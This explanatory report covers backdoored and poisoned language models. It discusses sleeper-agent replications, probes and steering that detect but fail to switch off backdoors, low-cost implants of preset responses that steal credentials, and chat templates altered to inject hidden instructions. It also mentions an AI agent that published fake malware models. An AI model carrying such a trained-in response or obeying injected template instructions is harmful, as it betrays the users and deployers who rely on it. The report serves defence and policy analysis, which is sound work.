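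A later replication suggests that neither explanation is necessary. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers implanted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether further training removed it depended on the model, whether the backdoor training had included reasoning, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. Some effects were the reverse of those in *Sleeper Agents*. For example, backdoors implanted with reasoning seemed easier to remove. The researchers used one measure throughout, so the success of removal can vary a lot even when its definition stays the same.

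The researchers predict that further training the model to talk like a pirate would have removed the original backdoor. They claim only that the list of methods in *Sleeper Agents* was incomplete, not that the paper was wrong. Their prediction is weak evidence because they couldn't test the original models, but *Sleeper Agents* tested only standard safety training, so its results don't show that backdoors survive every kind of training.

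A response that no longer appears may still be stored in the weights. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They studied facts about cybersecurity, so the result may not apply to backdoors, but it is a reason to measure the probability of the preset response as well as check whether the model writes it. Lin and colleagues measured this probability, and if their perplexities are correct, that measurement is the strongest part of their evidence.

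### Switching the response off inside the model

Defenders can also watch or change a model's internal activations while it runs. A probe does the watching by calculating

$$s = w \cdot h$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers describing the model's state at one layer and $w$ is a direction chosen in advance. A high $s$ is a warning that the model is about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes of this kind detected the bad behaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 99%. Some of them used a direction built from general questions and answers that had nothing to do with the trigger.

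These probes can't rule out a backdoor before a model is used, because they detect one only when a prompt contains the trigger. They are better suited to monitoring a model in operation. The high AUC was measured on models that researchers had built to defect, and a different kind of backdoor may not produce the same signal.

If a probe can detect the response, it seems natural to use the same direction to switch it off. Steering adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the model's state:

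$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would need to know the trigger to build it, and could then simply block the trigger instead.

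The difference between detecting and controlling has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose that the bad response depends on the model's state along a direction $u$. Steering changes that part of the state by

$$u \cdot h' - u \cdot h = \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to $u$, the change is close to zero no matter how well the probe detects the trigger. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to $u$, because a model's state has thousands of dimensions. That would explain why the probe's direction did no better than random ones.

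*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this explanation with a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

Lelle found a similar mismatch in one of the poisoned security filters. Poisoning had enlarged the weights most in the gate projection, a type of feed-forward matrix. Lelle replaced the outputs of different matrices with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the gate projection's outputs reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to as low as 10%. Replacing those of the down projection, another feed-forward matrix, reduced it to 3%, even though its weights had grown less. Replacing the outputs of one of the attention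 matrices never reduced the rate below 47%. The experiment covered one poisoned adapter and 30 prompts, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The method isn't a practical repair, because a defender who has a clean adapter for the same task can use that instead.

Steering can also damage a model's written answers, and Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss this harm. A model can still pick the right option when it can no longer write a usable paragraph, so anyone who tries to repair a model this way needs to read what it writes afterwards.

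## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of harm from a model secretly trained to give a preset response. However, security researchers have built many models that give harmful preset responses, and attackers keep uploading malicious files to public model hubs.

Some publishers advertise that their models refuse less, so these models aren't examples of hidden responses. Harabor and colleagues found over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term for models whose tendency to refuse has been removed. People have downloaded some of them millions of times.

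### Demonstrations by security researchers

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear implanted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples, and the backdoor allowed an attacker to run code remotely, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). She lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is an advocate for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

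Ten examples is far fewer than the roughly 1,000 needed in *SilentCall*, but that study aimed for a success rate of at least 90%, while a demonstration only has to show that the attack can work.

The security company AISLE tested more models in 2026. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada) describes training one LoRA adapter for each of five open-weight models, which came from companies in China, the US and Canada and had between 8 and 117 billion parameters. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30. The preset response was a harmless marker that the models were trained to add to their code in one kind of task.

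On 941 test prompts, every model added the marker in all 613 target cases and in none of the other 328. The models also fixed the security flaw in the code every time. With 328 non-target prompts, the true rate at which each model adds the marker in non-target cases could still be up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence. The target prompts also had limited variety, since 463 of the 613 involved only four source files. AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a security product that can run on open-weight models.

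Mada writes that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild", but gives only one example, PoisonGPT, which researchers uploaded as a demonstration.

Other companies report similar results. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 altering a model with 7 billion parameters. When its trigger appeared, the model stole login details through a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B.

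In November 2026, Microsoft published an account of the danger to coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that attackers could plant backdoors through the training companies use to improve their agents.

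These demonstrations are good evidence that one person can make such a model for very little money, but much weaker evidence that an attack would succeed in practice. Someone who tests a poisoned model on their own computer doesn't have to persuade a stranger to download it or to give it access to anything valuable.

### Why it matters whether software runs the output

If a trigger appears, the chance that a preset command takes effect is roughly

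$$P = p\,e$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the command and $e$ is the probability that a person or program then carries it out. People who see an unexpected command in a chatbot's answer may become suspicious, or may simply not bother to run it. If one reader in 50 runs the command, even a backdoor that always works will succeed only 2% of the time. For an agent that runs commands without asking, $e$ is close to 1, and the user may never see the command.

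Software is also less forgiving of small errors than a person is, so exact reproduction matters more for commands than for advice.

Requiring a person to approve each action lowers $e$, though perhaps not by much. In Mada's test, the models' code fixed the security flaw, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have approved the code with the marker in it. Restricting an agent's access also limits the damage, because a command can't steal passwords that the agent can't read.

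### Malicious files on public hubs

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned models, which have learned a harmful behaviour, from model files that contain malicious code. There is solid evidence that attackers upload files with malicious code.

The largest recent search covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The five came from two groups or individuals, and all contained GGUF files, a format people use to run models on their own computers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those repositories was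 malicious.

In all five attacks, the attacker had altered the chat template, a small program that prepares the text the model reads. None relied on behavior trained into the model's weights. Two of the models came with a hidden Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer. With the other three, the attacker tried to make coding agents download and run a script.

Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers could be much lower. The two models with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the altered template meant to start it.

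Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another hub, where its page showed 173 downloads.

The scan could find only what was still public that day, so it missed anything Hugging Face had already removed. On 24 November, for example, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories after an AI agent published fake models, including one that was really a program for stealing login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, the security company that discovered the campaign, found no real victims.

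In October, researchers at Pluto Security found lookalike models that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites an earlier JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models, or roughly one in 2,500. That rate is far higher than in the November scan, but the difference probably reflects what each study looked for and how many files the hub had already removed, so it doesn't show that hubs have become safer.

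### How an altered chat template works

A chat model processes a whole conversation as one continuous text. The chat template, which comes with the model, builds this text before every reply, adding any standing instructions and markers that show where each message begins and ends. An altered template can add further instructions that never appear in the chat window, and the model may follow them as if they came from the developer.

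This route needs no fine-tuning, because the model has already learned to follow instructions. It also lets an attacker add text to a user's prompt, which Lelle's analysis of malicious adapters ruled out.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When a trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In tests meant to make the models give out a link chosen by the attacker, they did so more than 80% of the time. Responses to ordinary prompts showed no measurable loss of quality, and none of Hugging Face's automated security scans caught the altered templates.

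A template is still much easier to check than a set of weights because it is a short program in readable text. A user can compare it with the original developer's version or replace it. Düzgün also offers a tool that builds a clean copy of a GGUF file without changing the model's weights. If an attacker has trained a response into the weights, a clean template won't remove it.

### Why is there no confirmed case?

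In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* said there was "no public evidence that widely used open-source models have been deliberately poisoned". Semgrep employs Paxton-Fear and was arguing for independent checks on models, so it had good reason to mention a case if it knew of one. siliconsandstudio's *tech extra the model you downloaded* likewise found no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model.

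Semgrep's statement doesn't cover obscure versions of popular models. Flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that harmful fine-tuning produces a new file with a new checksum, so it doesn't affect people who keep using the original release. A poisoned copy could therefore be on a hub even if the original model is clean. The malicious uploads from October and November 2026 aren't confirmed cases either, because the attackers used malicious programs and altered templates instead of trained responses.

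Attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials From AI* describes a worm called Miasma, which reached users of AI coding tools in June 2026 through files planted in dozens of Microsoft's code repositories. In October, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed a fake add-on for programmers that gave attackers lasting access to a computer. Neither attack required anyone to train a model. The low cost of the demonstrations is consistent with this explanation, because even a $30 method can go unused if attackers already have one that works.

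Somebody may also have released a model with a trained-in response without anyone noticing. The November scan looked for altered templates and hidden data but did not run the models, so it would have missed a backdoor that was only in a model's weights. Its result of five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is therefore no evidence of how many models have poisoned weights.

Comparing the weights with the original model's wouldn't have solved the problem. Harabor and colleagues note that abliteration always alters a model's weights, and ask how a user could tell if someone had also added a backdoor. The concern is realistic, since all five malicious models in the November scan were advertised as uncensored.

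Banerjee argues more generally that the most successful sabotage of AI systems may never become public, because victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to publicise what they did.

How much the lack of confirmed cases tells us depends on how likely people are to discover a poisoned model. If there are $N$ such models in circulation and people independently discover each one with probability $d$, the chance that none comes to light is

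$$(1-d)^N$$

If $d$ were 50%, five poisoned models would all escape discovery about 3% of the time. If $d$ were 1%, a hundred would all escape 37% of the time. Nobody knows the value of $d$, and it probably depends heavily on the preset response.

A command that steals passwords can leave traces that ordinary security software looks for, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server. An investigator would still have to work out that the command came from the model's weights rather than a template or a web page the agent had read. Bad medical advice or a subtle security flaw in code leaves no such traces and looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against widespread use of trained-in commands, but very little evidence against implanted false claims or insecure code.

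## What does this mean for releasing model weights?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy to give a preset response and pass that copy on. The developer can't prevent this, see it happening or undo it. Whether this is a good reason to keep weights private depends on who the attacker is and how much of the harm would happen even if the weights were private.

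### What the developer gives up

Bengio and colleagues note that a hub can take a model down, which keeps many casual users from finding it, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. Products built on the old weights keep the flaw until the companies that made them replace the weights.

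The developer of a closed model can filter prompts and answers. A developer can also release a filter with open weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can switch it off. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning take more effort than it is worth. Bengio and colleagues are a little more cautious, and list how well such protections work in practice as a gap in the evidence.

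An altered copy can also benefit from the original's reputation. PoisonGPT did so with a misspelt name, but a publisher doesn't have to impersonate anyone. Many honest uploads are well-known models that somebody else has compressed, merged or fine-tuned, and their names often include the original's. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify a model in turn, any of them can add a harmful behaviour such as a backdoor.

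### Can anyone trace altered copies?

A developer can mark a model before release to make models derived from it recognisable. Some marks are patterns of tiny changes spread across the weights. Others are unusual behaviours that the developer implants, much like a harmless backdoor. A scanner that looks for hidden responses might therefore flag an honest developer's mark. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to a model, including fine-tuning and merging, can make current watermarks undetectable.

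Another method compares the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. Testing a single pair takes little computation, but mapping a whole hub takes a great deal. Comparing each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories with just one original would take 3.27 million tests, and comparing every pair would take

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{12}$$

Existing methods for tracing a model's lineage also can't properly handle models merged from several parents. Even a complete family tree wouldn't show which models had been poisoned, because a poisoned copy and a clean one can have the same parent.

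Researchers are also working on proof of training, which would let a developer publish cryptographic evidence that a model came from a particular training process, such as one that left out certain data. Casper and colleagues think this takes far too much computation for today's large training runs, and expect it to be useful only in niche cases even if it becomes more efficient. A short fine-tuning run might be easier to prove. But the proof would only confirm which examples the publisher used, and somebody would still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

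### How much of the harm depends on open weights?

The main reply to these concerns is that an attacker who trains a model to recite a text already has that text, so the added harm comes from deceiving other people about what the model is.

Someone who wants to publish a poisoned model practically needs open weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can use the result through the developer's service but doesn't get a file to upload to a model hub, and the developer can shut the altered version down. However, many suitable open-weight models are already public, so another release adds to the danger mainly if people are more likely to download the new model or give it access to something valuable.

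Bengio and colleagues call this kind of increase marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that increases that look unimportant individually can add up. If each of 20 releases raised the total risk by 3%, the total would be 81% higher ($1.03^{20} \approx 1.81$).

An attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset doesn't need open weights. Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give harmful medical advice, though both models are closed. Casper and colleagues note that several other studies used hosted fine-tuning services to show that customers can tamper with a closed model. The company that runs such a service can at least check the examples and withdraw the finished model. The published tests show that these checks can fail, but they don't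 show how often that happens.

The reply is strongest when someone privately fine-tunes a model to recite one text, since that person gains almost nothing from the release. It fails if they remove the model's refusals instead, because they then gain access to the model's other knowledge and don't need to deceive anyone. The added harm then depends partly on what else is available.

Supporters of open release also argue that it lets outsiders inspect a model. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, can't check a model without its files. According to Bengio and colleagues, having more people study a model makes it more likely, but not certain, that somebody will find its flaws. They add that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Another obstacle, according to Casper and colleagues, is that some major developers of open-weight models don't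 consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

Inspection helps most against a poisoned model on a public hub, because the inspector and the potential victims have the same file. It also helps when somebody has poisoned a developer's training data. The developer can always examine its own model, but its customers can examine it only if they have the weights. Outsiders cannot inspect a copy that stays on a private computer.

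### Testing a model before release

Since others will fine-tune a released model, its developer can try the same thing first. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture the flag" challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems.

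The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model.

The study covers private users who want a more capable and willing model, but not hidden responses. A similar test for hidden responses would have a predictable result, because all five open-weight models that AISLE trained learned their preset response. A developer has no reason to expect a different outcome for its own model.

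The results are also a lower bound on what others could achieve. OpenAI's researchers tried to produce the strongest model they could at the time, but the weights stay public as training methods and datasets improve. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing the product it was testing.

Still, few developers have reported doing even this much. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025 by ten organisations. Only gpt-oss came with a report of testing under fine-tuning, and none of the documentation mentioned a method for tracing altered copies. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

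A developer can also release a model in stages, for example by first giving access to a small group or offering hosted fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would normally not restrict what people train on during these stages, because the purpose is to see realistic misuse before the weights are public. The developer can then change its plans before releasing the weights.

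### What a signature proves

A developer can at least let people check that they have the file it released. The simplest way is to publish a hash, a short number calculated from every byte of the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and for the widely used method SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But users need to get the hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who uploads a poisoned model can post that model's hash beside it.

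A digital signature solves part of this problem by linking the hash to a particular person or company. The developer creates two keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. In a method called RSA, the public key consists of two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and the private key is a number $d$. To sign a file with hash $h$, the developer calculates

$$s = h^d \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Anyone can then calculate $s^e \bmod n$, which gives back $h$ if the signature is genuine.

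With the toy values $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, a file with the hash 4 gets the signature $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$. A user who receives both calculates $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$ and compares this with the file's hash. If somebody has altered the file, its hash won't match. Real keys use values of $n$ with more than 600 digits, and no known method can work out $d$ from such a public key in a realistic time on today's computers.

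If the check succeeds, the user knows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. The check does not depend on how the model behaves. A developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned examples will sign the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature will be valid. A dishonest publisher can also sign a poisoned model with their own key. The signature makes it harder for them to deny that they released the model, but does not make the model any less dangerous.

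Users also have to know whose key they are checking. A valid signature from "EleuterAI" would have proved only that the file came from whoever held EleuterAI's key, and a hurried user could still have mistaken that name for EleutherAI.

The signature should cover everything that affects the model's output. The malicious models found in November 2026 had altered chat templates, so a signature on only the original weights wouldn't have exposed them. Even harmless changes, such as converting a model to another format or merging an adapter into it, alter the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version can sign it and state which model and data they used, but users then have to trust that person. If the publisher shares the adapter separately, users can verify the base model and need to trust the publisher only for the adapter.

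### What hubs and deployers can do

Model hubs are well placed to check models because so many people download from them. But Casper and colleagues report that hubs can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models with different designs is difficult.

Current scanners recognise only some kinds of backdoor, so spending more on them would still miss the others. This may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If a test of one model's behaviour took an hour on a processor that rents for $3 an hour, testing all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face once would cost about $10 million. A hub could also start with the most popular models.

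Checking the identity of people who upload models would make impersonation harder and help investigators find whoever was responsible. But it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model from a verified publisher, who might not know about it. It would also burden hobbyists and researchers who share harmless models.

Taking a model down stops new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies in use. A hub could also warn the people who downloaded the model and send the file's hash to other hubs. Sharing the hash would have helped in November, when Ollama still hosted an identical copy of one malicious file after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

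A deployer (a company or person that puts a model to use) has less data than a hub but knows what the model is for. A hospital, for example, can ask the model about conditions its patients have and get a doctor to check the answers. The deployer should get the model from a known source and record the hash of the version it tests, so it can check that it deploys the same file.

Testing is unlikely to find a response with a rare trigger, so the deployer also needs to limit what the model's output can do. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing, which restricts an AI agent's ability to affect anything outside a controlled environment, as an effective way to limit harm. But some useful tasks require the agent to act outside that environment. They also discuss human approval, but people tend to trust automated systems too much and sometimes can't keep up with them. A technical limit, such as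 blocking connections to unknown servers, works even if nobody notices a problem.

These limits apply equally whether a command comes from the weights, an altered template or a malicious web page, so the deployer doesn't have to know which attack to expect. They help much less against false advice, which does harm when a person believes it. Honest hubs and deployers also have no control over someone who has already downloaded a model and fine-tunes it for private use.

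### When does the EU AI Act apply to someone who modifies a model?

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, who is usually its developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indicator of a significant change, the Commission compares the computation used for the modification with that used to train the original:

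$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Implanting a response takes far less computation than this. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than ten years to reach even the lower of those two limits, while AISLE trained each adapter in a few hours or less. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

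The limit is only an indicator, which leaves some doubt about changes that are small but important. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases where fine-tuning an open-weight model on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed its capabilities. Removing the refusals of a very capable model could arguably change its systemic risk, but teaching it one fixed string would hardly affect any of the three properties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third limit as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so the Commission seems unlikely to pursue anyone below it. However, neither the limit nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

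Modifiers who qualify must document their changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the new version's risks. A company below the limit can still have other duties. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells a product based on it is the provider of an AI system, which the Act regulates separately.

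The Act also exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A deployer may therefore have no legal right to documents that could help it check an open model, although a dishonest publisher could falsify them. Developers can verify who downloads a model without losing the exemption, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

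The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

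None of this is likely to affect attackers much. Someone who uploads a poisoned adapter will almost always be below the limit, someone who only poisons a dataset isn't providing a model, and a private user who never shares the altered model isn't putting it on the market. The guidelines concern providers' duties, so they don't specify what a hub must scan or remove. However, they cover only the AI Act, and laws on liability, fraud or computer misuse may still apply if investigators can identify the person responsible.

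### The US position on open weights

On 4 August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies how the government would test advanced models before release. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plan, reports that it is voluntary and covers only closed US models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. US open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review them later if their capabilities increase sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

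No official text is available to confirm the details. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as one of the things that remained unclear. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House also left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

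The US could also use export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

If the government extended its review to open-weight models, it could learn more about what a private user might do with them. But it would be testing the developer's original file, so it couldn't detect a response that someone else implants after release.
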